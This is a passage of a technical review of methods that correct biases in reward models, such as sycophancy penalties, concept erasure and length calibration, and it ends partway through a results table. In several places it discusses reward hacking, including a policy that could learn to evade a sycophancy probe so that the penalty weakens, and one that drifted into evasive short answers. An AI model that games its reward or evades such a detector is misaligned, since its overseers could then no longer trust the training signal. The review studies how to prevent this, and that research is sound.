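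The experiment also omits an obvious baseline. Sharma and colleagues had already made a reward model less sycophantic by starting the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Best-of-N selection with this model consistently produced less sycophantic responses than selection with the unmodified one. The method needs no labels, probe or access to activations. Papadatos and Freedman compared their surrogate only with the original reward, so it is unclear whether the probe works better than adding such an exchange.

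### Deriving λ from a constraint

The ratio of 0.75 is a convention. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, instead derive λ from the requirement that, when a user holds a false belief, the trained policy must not endorse it more often than the starting policy did. Among the many policies that meet this requirement, they choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would produce, and prove that it is unique. Training on the reward r − λA, where A is 1 if a response endorses the false belief and 0 if it does not, produces this policy.

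Let q be the starting policy's rate of agreement. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers and m₀ the average over its other answers. Because training reweights each answer by the exponential of its reward divided by β, the trained policy's rate of agreement is

q·e^(−λ/β)·m₁ / [q·e^(−λ/β)·m₁ + (1 − q)·m₀].

This equals q when e^(−λ/β)·m₁ = m₀, which gives

λ = β·log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if that is negative. Suppose the starting policy agrees 30% of the time, agreeing answers all score 1.5, corrections all score 1.0 and β is 0.5. Ordinary training would raise the rate of agreement to 54%. A penalty of 0.5 keeps it at 30%.

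In that example, λ is simply the difference between the two scores. When scores vary within each group, the highest ones dominate m₁ and m₀. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with means μ and variances σ², the formula becomes

λ = (μ₁ − μ₀) + (σ₁² − σ₀²)/(2β).

If agreeing answers and corrections have the same mean score but standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.4, respectively, the required penalty is 0.2 at β = 0.5 and 1.0 at β = 0.1. So stronger optimization can require a larger penalty even when the reward model is unchanged. Papadatos and Freedman's rule doesn't account for this, because it depends only on the spread of the scores.

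The derived penalty is also more selective, because it is zero on prompts where training would not increase agreement and never applies when the user is right. Applying it therefore requires knowing which users are wrong. Calculating λ for every prompt would take too much computation at scale, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single λ that meets the requirement on average. Since the target is the starting policy's rate of agreement, any sycophancy from before training remains.

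Their experiments test the account of how sycophancy grows, not the correction. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. They used different system prompts to generate the two sets, so some of the difference in score may come from style. Still, if the need for a correction varies this much between prompts, a single λ will be too weak for some and unnecessary for many.

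Papadatos and Freedman's earlier experiment only partly validates the single-λ penalty, although Shapira and colleagues cite it as empirical validation. Papadatos and Freedman subtracted an unbounded probe reading on all prompts and set λ by the spread of the readings. Their experiment supports subtracting a signal of agreement, but it did not test the derived value of λ. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector will be noisy and that a policy may learn to exploit its errors.

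### Later penalties

No published work appears to have used reinforcement learning to train a policy on Papadatos and Freedman's surrogate reward. The closest later work detects sycophancy from the text.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward from 89 criteria that a language model scores separately, so anyone can see and change the weight on sycophancy. The language model scores sycophancy by comparing a response with fresh responses to the same prompt without the user's opinion. This comparison can separate sincere agreement from flattery, which is difficult for a probe given only one response. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B when fitted to each model's own rankings of responses.

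They then made the weight more negative, selected the best response to each prompt and fine-tuned the models on these responses. The models rated texts on a five-point scale after the user claimed to like or dislike them. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between ratings of liked and disliked texts in all three models, even for arguments, which were absent from training. Some difference remained, partly because a heavy penalty can favour a sycophantic response that the judge mistakenly gave a low sycophancy score. The responses came from fixed pools, so the models could not search for such mistakes.

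Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, did use reinforcement learning. Their GRPO reward has five terms, one of which uses a text classifier to penalize hedging and agreement with the user's stated opinion. Sycophancy fell across five base models, by up to 17 points on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer, a form of pressure absent from the training data. This drop reflects the whole reward, whose other terms favour following the evidence and holding a position under pressure. Without a minimum length, the policy had drifted into evasive answers of under 60 tokens by step 400. This is the same danger as with the bland poem comments, observed here in actual training.

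Another option is to adjust λ during training. *IR³* (2026) splits a reconstructed reward into a clean part and a part that rewards hacking. One of its methods optimizes only the clean part, much as erasure would, and another subtracts the hacking part with a fixed weight. A third raises the weight when measured hacking exceeds a ceiling and lowers it when hacking subsides. An adaptive weight would solve the problem that the right λ depends on the strength of optimization. But it relies entirely on the detector. If the policy learned to evade a sycophancy probe, measured sycophancy would fall and the penalty weight would fall with it.

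Some evidence suggests that a probe can keep working when it is used to guide training. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used a probe on a frozen base model as the reward and cut hallucinations by 58%, though that probe measured factual uncertainty, not flattery.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between penalizing the expression of a concept and penalizing reliance on it. Papadatos and Freedman's surrogate penalizes expression by lowering the reward for responses that look sycophantic. A restriction on reliance would let the reward model detect agreement but prevent agreement from raising a response's score. Fel and colleagues applied such a restriction to language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters trained directly on preference pairs. It reduced sycophancy where changes to the data or the loss alone had failed.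 In a reward model with a linear head, the simplest restriction of this kind is to erase the concept direction from the last hidden state.

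## Projecting out length, hedging, position and sycophancy

Fein and colleagues erased concept directions from the last hidden state of five reward models. The edit removed most of the hedging bias and much of the length bias. It reduced position bias in only some models, and it failed on sycophancy.

Three of the models come from Skywork and share a training pipeline: Skywork-Llama-8B, Skywork-Qwen-8B and the much smaller Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. AllenAI-Llama-8B is another recent model, and DeBERTa is older and weaker. Skywork-Llama-8B ranked first on RewardBench2, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the best response highest.

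Fein and colleagues found each direction by difference of means, because that method had detected concepts best in AxBench, an earlier comparison of such techniques. They set α to 1 in every experiment except one on stated confidence.

To erase several directions at once, they first made the directions perpendicular with the Gram–Schmidt procedure. The order of the directions doesn't affect the edited reward, because the same α applies to the whole space they span.

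### Length

Fein and colleagues wanted a correct answer to beat an incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer was concise or verbose. They did not try to make reward unrelated to length, because a longer answer can be a better one. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, 100 times. For each problem, they kept one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively, and had the same model expand the correct one to an average of 477 words. The length direction points from the concise correct solutions to the verbose ones.

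The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, before and after erasure.

| Reward model | Concise correct (%) | Verbose correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

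The four recent models all penalized verbosity. Erasure closed about three quarters of the gap for AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Qwen-8B and barely affected accuracy on concise answers. For Skywork-Llama-8B the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

After the length direction was projected out, DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose answers fell by 37 points, and it did slightly worse than chance on both kinds of answer. It had previously scored the longer answer higher, and the longer answer happened to be correct, so the drop did not reflect a loss of mathematical ability.

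The direction came only from maths problems, but it also changed scores on the varied prompts of RewardBench2. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa. It rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, as we would expect after removing a penalty on verbosity. A developer who looked only at this correlation would conclude the edit had made AllenAI-Llama-8B more biased.

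### Hedging

For hedging, Fein and colleagues wanted the reward to rank four versions of an answer in this order: correct and direct, correct and hedged, wrong and hedged, wrong and direct. They tested this on GSM8K-MC (a multiple-choice version of GSM8K), MMLU's exam questions, PlausibleQA's factual questions, and a mixture of BigBench tasks.

Before erasure, hedging a correct answer made it outscore a wrong one less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Erasure reduced this penalty from 27.1 points to 0.8 in Skywork-Llama-8B, and the other models' penalties ended between −3.6 and 1.8 points. On GSM8K-MC, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer without the hedge 0.7% of the time before erasure and 60.2% of the time after.

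After erasure, the edited models tended to favour direct answers on questions they got right and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B had originally favoured the direct version of a correct answer almost always, whether or not it ranked the options for that question correctly. After erasure, it favoured the direct version on 65.4% of the questions it got right and 33.7% of those it got wrong. This is probably because p captures only the average effect of adding a hedge. The part that varies from answer to answer stays in the hidden state and appears to reflect how well the reward model can judge the answer. One exception was Skywork-Qwen-8B on GSM8K-MC, which still favoured the direct version on 60.8% of the questions it got wrong.

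Erasure also weakened a preference that Fein and colleagues wanted to keep. A direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged one, but the edited Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged answer higher on about a third of the MMLU questions it got right. A policy trained on this reward might hedge answers it could have given plainly.

The hedging direction also transferred to RewardBench2. Across the five models, erasing it changed the preferred response in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty of the newly preferred responses at 3.29 out of 10 on average, compared with 2.40 for the responses they replaced.

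### Stated confidence

In a related experiment, Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "confidence: medium" or "confidence: high" to each answer and recorded which ending earned the highest reward. A well-calibrated reward model should prefer higher confidence on questions that it gets right. They erased directions for the three confidence levels at several strengths and measured how preferred confidence correlated with correctness.

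| Reward model | No edit | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | **0.386** | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | **0.146** | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | **0.332** | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | **0.353** | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | **0.037** |

At α = 1.5, calibration nearly vanished in all four recent models. Projection at that strength reverses and halves the head's preference along each erased direction. Any information about correctness along those directions also changes sign, so it can cancel information from the rest of the hidden state.

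Full erasure worked best for the two Qwen-based models but harmed the two Llama-based ones, which were better calibrated to begin with. Skywork-Llama-8B lost almost two thirds of its correlation at α = 1. A developer would therefore need answers of known correctness to choose the erasure strength, just as they would need data to choose λ for a penalty.

### Position

Fein and colleagues put the correct answer to each multiple-choice question in positions A to D in turn and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions. They then erased a direction for each position.

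DeBERTa, which strongly favoured the last option, improved most. Its standard deviation on GSM8K-MC fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points. AllenAI-Llama-8B's fell from 10.8 to 7.9, but Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's fell only from 17.2 to 16.0, and Skywork-Llama-8B's did not improve.

A second test listed the options in a sentence and compared accuracy when the correct option came first with accuracy when it came last. On maths questions, the gap shrank from 37.2 to 8.7 points for DeBERTa and from 24.3 to 19.1 for Skywork-Llama-8B. On MMLU, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's gap grew from 3.3 to 5.5 points.

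The results may be uneven because position can affect accuracy in two ways. The reward model may add a fixed bonus to answers in a certain position, which projection can remove. But it may also score options less accurately when they appear late in a list, and deleting part of the hidden state cannot restore that accuracy.

### Accuracy and the size of the reward

Erasing these directions reduced general accuracy only slightly. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 was 70.1% both before any edit and after erasing hedging, and 69.3% after erasing length, position or all three concepts together. Among recent models, the largest drop from erasing a single concept was in AllenAI-Llama-8B, which fell from 79.8% to 77.9% after the length direction was erased.

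Fein and colleagues also showed statistically that no edit lowered scores by more than five percentage points on average. That limit is lenient, since only about five points separated the top five models on the leaderboard.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so it can miss large changes in the gaps between them. In one Skywork model, erasing hedging cut the average lead of chosen responses over rejected ones from 20.2 points to 5.2. Yet no Skywork model lost more than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy from that edit. At a fixed β, training on the smaller reward would be much weaker.

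Fein and colleagues think the gaps narrowed because the projection removed rewards inflated by surface features. But the direction may have captured more than hedging. Because the head is linear, the figures imply that this one direction supplied about three quarters of the original gap. Phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" seem unlikely to account for that much of the difference between good and bad responses on a general benchmark.

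### Sycophancy

In the sycophancy test, the user suggested an answer in a sentence added to the prompt. The direction for agreement came from comparing responses that gave the user's answer with responses that gave a different one. Before any edit, wrong suggestions swayed all five models on questions whose answers they ranked correctly without a suggestion. The rate ranged from 24% for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63% for DeBERTa.

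Agreement can also help, because a correct suggestion can lead the reward model to the right answer when it would otherwise have ranked the options wrongly. Fein and colleagues therefore measured harmful agreement on questions the model got right unaided and helpful agreement on questions it got wrong.

Averaged over the five models and four datasets, erasure reduced harmful agreement by about 5.5 points and helpful agreement by 24. Skywork-Qwen-8B's results on BigBench were more typical than the worst case, with harmful agreement falling from 36.5% to 16.0% and helpful agreement from 57.0% to 16.8%. The worst result was AllenAI-Llama-8B's on GSM8K-MC, where erasure reduced helpful agreement from 96.3% to 27.6% and increased harmful agreement from 75.6% to 88.7%.

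Making a reward model ignore the user's opinion inevitably removes some helpful agreement. If the model ignored the opinion completely, it would keep its unaided rankings, and the rates of helpful and harmful agreement would both be close to zero. However, harmful agreement mostly remained after the edit, so the reward model lost much of the benefit of users' opinions and was still vulnerable to their mistakes.

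AllenAI-Llama-8B's result on GSM8K-MC also suggests that, for many of the answers that changed rank, the direction tracked correctness more closely than agreement with the user. The edit subtracts (w·p)(p·h) from each answer's reward. If p·h were always higher for answers that agreed with the user, erasure would have moved helpful and harmful agreement the same way, but they moved in opposite ways.

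This fits Fein and colleagues' explanation that agreement and useful signal lie along the same direction in the hidden state. Erasing that direction removes some of the reward model's evidence about which answer is right. A penalty based on a linear probe along the same direction would have the same problem.

The choice of examples could produce a similar effect. If the suggested answers were correct more often than the alternatives, the difference of means would include correctness even in a network that represented the two concepts separately. Papadatos and Freedman tried to avoid this by labelling agreement with a correct user as non-sycophantic. Their approach requires the hidden state to distinguish harmful from helpful agreement, but Fein and colleagues found little sign of a linear distinction at the final layer.

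### Low- and high-complexity biases

Fein and colleagues call a bias low-complexity if erasing a few directions largely corrects it, and high-complexity otherwise. They classify length, hedging and position as low-complexity biases and sycophancy as a high-complexity one.

They also put sensitivity to model style in the high-complexity group. To measure it, they compared how probable a response was under one language model with how probable it was under a panel of others, then correlated the difference with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's rewards and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 0.37. They did not test erasure on style.

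As a separate check on the grouping, they used iterative nullspace projection. This method trains a linear classifier to distinguish two groups of hidden states, projects out the direction the classifier used, and trains a second classifier on what remains. Each classifier is scored by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. If a single direction holds all the linear information, the second classifier should score about 0.5.

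| Bias | AUC of first classifier | AUC after removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |

The ranges cover the five reward models. Hedging fits the low-complexity description best. Length mostly fits it too, but in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the smallest Skywork model, the second classifier still reached 0.77, so that model seems to encode length along several directions.

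The figures for style don't clearly support its place in the high-complexity group. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, removing one direction reduced the AUC for style from 0.85 to 0.53, similar to the drop for position from 0.89 to 0.51.

The sycophancy figures measure something different from the others. For length, the classifier distinguished long responses from short ones, but for sycophancy it had to distinguish harmful agreement from helpful agreement, rather than agreement from disagreement. Its low scores indicate that it would be hard to remove one kind of agreement with a linear edit and keep the other. They don't show whether agreement itself lies along a single direction.

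A low AUC after projection doesn't guarantee the bias is gone, either. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's position bias barely changed in the multiple-choice test, even though a linear classifier could no longer detect position after one projection. The check removes a classifier's direction, whereas the repair removes differences of means, and a direction that lets a classifier detect position need not be the one that affects the reward. Nonlinear classifiers may also recover a concept that linear ones miss.

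Fein and colleagues describe their taxonomy as empirical and do not claim that the low-complexity biases are strictly linear inside the network, so the labels are best read as a summary of which repairs worked.

### A length correction from outside the model

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct length bias without access to the reward model's internals. They treat each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

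r(x) = r*(x) + b(length of x).

They estimate b by scoring a large set of responses and fitting a smooth curve of reward against character count, then subtract the curve's value from each score. At each length, the curve's value comes from a straight line fitted mainly to responses of similar length, with outliers given less weight. Calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

The method assumes that responses of different lengths are equally good on average. If longer responses tend to be better, the correction also removes some of the reward they deserve.

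Like erasure, calibration adapts to the size and sign of each model's bias. Across 33 reward models, it reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02 on the original RewardBench. A fixed penalty of one point per 1,000 characters reduced it only to 0.21. The models score on different scales, so the same penalty was too weak for some and made others favour short responses.

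Huang and colleagues also trained policies with the corrected scores, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges responses to open-ended instructions and the results are statistically adjusted for length. For one Llama 3 policy, the win rate was 41.0% with the original reward, 48.4% with the fixed penalty and 50.5% with calibration. The pairs came from five existing responses to each prompt, so training could not produce new responses that exploited the corrected reward.

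### Best-of-64 selection

Fein and colleagues compared erasure with this calibration on the same five reward models. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each prompt. For AlpacaEval, they fitted both methods on 293 prompts and tested them on another 512. They computed a new length direction by contrasting the two longest and two shortest responses to each prompt. For GSM8K, they fitted both methods on 512 questions and tested them on 807.

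The next table gives the average correlation between reward and length among responses to the same prompt, and the length-adjusted win rate against responses selected by the unmodified reward model. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation: no repair | Erasure | Calibration | Win rate: erasure | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.005 | 0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
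| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | 0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | 0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | 0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

The average size of the correlation was 0.103 without a repair, 0.035 with erasure and 0.116 with calibration. But when Fein and colleagues pooled the responses to all prompts, calibration reduced the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, as it was designed to do.

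A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a factual question has answers of 100 and 200 characters that both score 1, and an essay prompt has answers of 900 and 1,000 characters that both score 3. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but a straight line fitted to all four points rises by about 0.25 points per 100 characters. Subtracting that line from the scores makes the shorter answer win on both prompts. Best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, so the correction introduces a bias toward shorter answers.

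On GSM8K, the average correlation was 0.076 without a repair, 0.007 with erasure and 0.096 with calibration. This time the calibrated models favoured longer answers. Harder questions may need longer solutions that earn lower scores. If so, correcting for the trend across all questions would favour longer answers within each question.

The reward models selected a correct GSM8K answer 62.8% of the time with erasure, compared with 62.1% when unmodified and 61.2% with calibration. Erasure's gain over the unmodified models came entirely from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by no more than 0.2 points. Most of calibration's loss came from AllenAI-Llama-8B, which fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

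AllenAI-Llama-8B was also the only model for which erasure led to worse responses on AlpacaEval. Its correlation with length moved closer to zero, but its win rate was only 46.2%, lower than with calibration. Its slight preference for shorter responses may have carried some information about quality. The model had also lost the most accuracy of the recent models when Fein and colleagues erased length on RewardBench2, although the direction they erased came from maths problems.

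Lamparth and colleagues re-evaluate these results in their paper on bias substitution. The two papers share three authors and report the same figures, so the second is not an independent replication. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the figures as showing that calibration improved the selected AlpacaEval responses for two reward models, worsened them for two and had no clear effect on one, while erasure improved them for four and worsened them for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Where responses got worse, calibration or erasure may have overcorrected for length or shifted the selection pressure to another feature. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it didn't measure other features of the selected responses.

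Lamparth and colleagues caution that they ran calibration at its standard strength without tuning it for each reward model, and that a weaker correction might have avoided some of the reversals. They also note that the adjusted win rate still depends partly on length. In an earlier test of a single model, it varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested response length changed.

This is the closest to a direct comparison between a penalty and erasure, because both were tested on the same reward models, prompts and candidate responses. But the penalty here, calibration, subtracts a function of the character count rather than a probe's output on the hidden state. A last-layer probe penalty with λ = w·p would have given exactly the same results as erasure.

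The two repairs also differ in that erasure used long and short responses to the same prompt, while calibration used a trend across prompts. That difference alone might explain erasure's lower within-prompt correlations. A fairer test, which neither paper includes, would first subtract each prompt's average length and reward, then fit the calibration curve to the differences.

Finally, nobody trained a policy on either repaired reward in this comparison. Lamparth and colleagues call best-of-64 a coarse substitute for training with a KL term. Sampling one of N responses with probability proportional to exp(r/β) would approach the ideal trained policy as N grew. Best-of-64 always takes the top response, which corresponds to letting β shrink to zero, so only the order of the scores matters. It therefore cannot show the effect of an edit that keeps the order but cuts the gaps between scores to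 a quarter of their size.

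## Editing the reward head and training policies on the result

HARVE and BiasReducer, two methods from 2026, change the reward head w, a single vector, and leave the hidden states alone. After the edit, the reward model runs as before. HARVE was tested only on fixed pairs of answers, whereas BiasReducer was also tested by training policies on the edited reward.

### HARVE's benchmark and edit

Liu and colleagues tested HARVE on RewardHackBench, their own set of 1,203 pairs, each with a sound answer and a flawed one. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys drafted or revised the sound answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to add one flaw, such as an invented case citation, a reversed burden of proof or a missing caveat. The rewrites were on average only 1% longer than the originals. The other 419 pairs came from an existing benchmark of general instructions.

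Eight reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters scored the sound answer higher in 68% to 84% of the test pairs, but each did poorly on some types of flaw. For example, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B scored the sound answer higher only 21% of the time when the flaw was a missing caveat.

For each reward model, Liu and colleagues targeted the three or four legal flaws that it handled worst on the training pairs. They computed each flaw's direction from the pairs that the model had ranked wrongly, about nine per flaw. If P is the projection onto the subspace that these directions span, the new head is

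w' = w − αPw.

They chose α separately for each model, using 79 development pairs and RM-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which the better answer always has the plainer style. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the sound answer scored higher.

| Reward model | α | Targeted flaws: original | Fine-tuned | Edited | Other flaws: original → edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 1.25 | 53.2 | 58.4 | 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 |
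| InternLM2 (1.8B) | 1.10 | 58.9 | 62.5 | 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 1.25 | 46.5 | 54.3 | 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 (3B) | 1.25 | 75.1 | 76.9 | 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 2.50 | 67.9 | 84.5 | 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 (8B) | 1.75 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 (8B) | 1.10 | 65.9 | 73.6 | 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 |
| InternLM2 (20B) | 1.60 | 73.2 | 75.4 | 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 |

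Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points on the targeted flaws, compared with 7.4 for the better of two fine-tuning baselines. Averaging the per-model results instead gives 24.0 and 7.3 points. On the other flaws, five models improved and three got slightly worse.

The fine-tuning used at most 942 pairs, only 157 of them from RewardHackBench, and kept the reward head frozen. The comparison therefore shows that HARVE beats a small amount of fine-tuning, but more retraining might do better.

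On RM-Bench Hard, the per-model scores rose by 5.3 points on average, though the paper's text gives 2.4. About half of the total gain came from RM-Mistral, which went from 44.4% to 65.1%. This benchmark also helped determine α, so it isn't an independent test. The averages also hide some trade-offs. For example, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B improved from 31.8% to 64.3% on chat but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on maths.

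### Why the selected strengths exceed 1

All eight selected strengths are greater than 1, so by the identity between the two repairs, every edit was a net penalty. The edit multiplies the head's weight on any direction in the subspace by 1 − α. HARVE's choice of pairs guarantees that this weight was positive for each targeted flaw, so the edit made it negative. At α = 2.5, RM-Mistral subtracts 1.5 times as many points for a targeted flaw as it used to add. Liu and colleagues describe strengths above 1 only as a stronger correction, so calling these edits penalties is an inference from the algebra.

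The algebra also suggests why full erasure wasn't enough. If the flawed answer leads by an average of m points across the pairs that define a direction, its average lead after the edit is (1 − α)m. Full erasure (α = 1) therefore leaves the two answers tied on average, and the sound answer moves ahead only when α is greater than 1.

A reward model should probably penalize flaws like invented citations rather than be indifferent to them, because an invented citation always makes a legal answer worse. Length and confidence are different because they are sometimes appropriate. When Fein and colleagues erased stated confidence at α = 1.5, they destroyed most of the reward models' calibration.

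### Style and the rest of the flaw

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the flaw directions mostly captured general style. They computed a style direction by contrasting long and short answers that were all sound, then split each flaw direction into a part along the style direction and a remainder. The average cosine between flaw and style directions was 0.40.

Removing only the style direction lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points. Removing only the remainders raised it by 5.3 points, and removing the whole flaw directions raised it by 16.7. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward hacking arises from directions that interact.

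A simpler explanation is that accuracy changes only when the sound answer overtakes the flawed one, so the two partial edits' effects on accuracy need not add up to the effect of the whole edit. If a flawed answer leads by 1 point and each partial edit removes 0.6, neither edit alone changes the ranking, but together they do. With a linear head and equal edit strengths, the partial edits' effects on the average lead in the defining pairs add up exactly to the effect of the whole edit. The ablation shows that HARVE removes more than style, but it is weak evidence of an interaction inside the network.

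HARVE's evaluation stopped at fixed pairs. Liu and colleagues list the absence of RLHF and inference-time optimization among its limitations.

### How BiasReducer chooses an edit

Three of the same researchers worked on BiasReducer, which covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It measures them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts each hidden state into coordinates, many of them zero, and can rebuild the hidden state from them.

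The coordinates of an ordinary sparse autoencoder are unlabeled. In BiasReducer, Liu and colleagues reserved one coordinate for each attribute and trained it to follow a measurement of the text, such as the word count. For most attributes, they also trained it on rewrites that deliberately increased or decreased the attribute. An extra coordinate absorbed changes common to all the rewrites. On held-out data, the correlation between coordinates and measurements averaged 0.55, compared with 0.26 when they trained an ordinary autoencoder and picked the best-matching coordinates afterwards.

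Let z be the reading of one attribute and C its covariance with the hidden state. BiasReducer removes a fraction α of the head's component along C. Because the reward is linear in h, its covariance with the reading becomes

Cov(w'·h, z) = w'·C = (1 − α)(w·C).

Half of the original covariance remains at α = 0.5 and none at α = 1. At α = 1.5, the covariance is half its original size, with the opposite sign. Because the reading z is an imperfect measure of the attribute, some correlation with actual length or sycophancy can remain even at α = 1.

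The gains depend heavily on the choice of C. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with the vector that the autoencoder uses to rebuild the same coordinate, average gains on three benchmarks fell from 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points to about half a point each. One likely reason is that C includes features that tend to accompany the attribute in the data, and the head also relies on some of them.

To choose α, Liu and colleagues tried twelve values from 0.125 to 2. They excluded any that lowered accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two percentage points, then took the remaining value that changed the scores most. Because the change in scores is proportional to α, this rule picks the largest value within the accuracy limit. A high α therefore means that a strong edit does little harm to general accuracy, but does not necessarily mean that the reward model has a strong bias.

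BiasReducer then selects edits for each new dataset without knowing which responses people preferred. It ranks the attributes twice, once by how strongly the reward varies with them and once by how much their edits would change the scores, and adds the two ranks. BiasReducer-S applies the top edit, and BiasReducer-M combines up to four within the same accuracy budget.

BiasReducer-M edited the length concept in a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork reward model at a strength of 1.5 on one dataset and 0.5 on another. Taken alone, the stronger edit reverses the sign of the reward's covariance with length, and the weaker one halves the covariance. On the second dataset, the top-ranked edit was to sycophancy, at a strength of 0.875.

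### Benchmark gains

The following table shows accuracy averaged over five reward models, in per cent. The fine-tuning column is the stronger of two baselines.

| Benchmark | Original | Fine-tuning | BiasReducer-S | BiasReducer-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard | 52.5 | 56.8 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 50.8 |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 73.9 |

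The largest gains came on Arena-StyleConflict, which Liu and colleagues built from 1,000 human preferences. In every pair, people chose the shorter response, which had no more formatting than the longer one, so a rule that always picked the shorter response would score 100%. RM-Bench Hard also favours plainer answers throughout. Neither benchmark can detect a reward model that has become biased against long or formatted answers, so the accuracy budget is the main safeguard against overcorrection.

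With α fixed at 1, a single edit to GRM-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, raised its score by 22.8 points on RM-Bench Hard and 22.0 on Arena-StyleConflict. With strengths chosen under the budget, the gains were 9.2 and 8.4 points. A developer who tuned α on the bias benchmarks alone would have chosen the stronger edit and lost more general accuracy.

### Policies trained on the edited reward

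For the downstream tests, Liu and colleagues used a Mistral-7B reward model and two policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of each response from 1 to 10 and separately judged whether it was needlessly verbose or sycophantic.

In best-of-N selection, the original and edited heads chose from the same candidates. At N = 256, BiasReducer-M shortened the selected Qwen3-4B responses from 265 words to 228 on average, and the Llama responses from 267 to 225. Quality hardly changed, from 4.96 to 4.97 for Qwen3-4B and from 4.43 to 4.49 for Llama. Increasing N from 16 to 256 lengthened the selected Qwen3-4B responses by 19 words with the original head and by 7 with the edited one.

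Liu and colleagues then trained both policies with GRPO for 80 rounds. For each policy, the two runs had the same starting weights, prompts, KL penalty and schedule, and differed only in the reward head. The results come from 100 held-out prompts.

| Policy | Training reward | Quality | Verbose | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
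| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | BiasReducer-M | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
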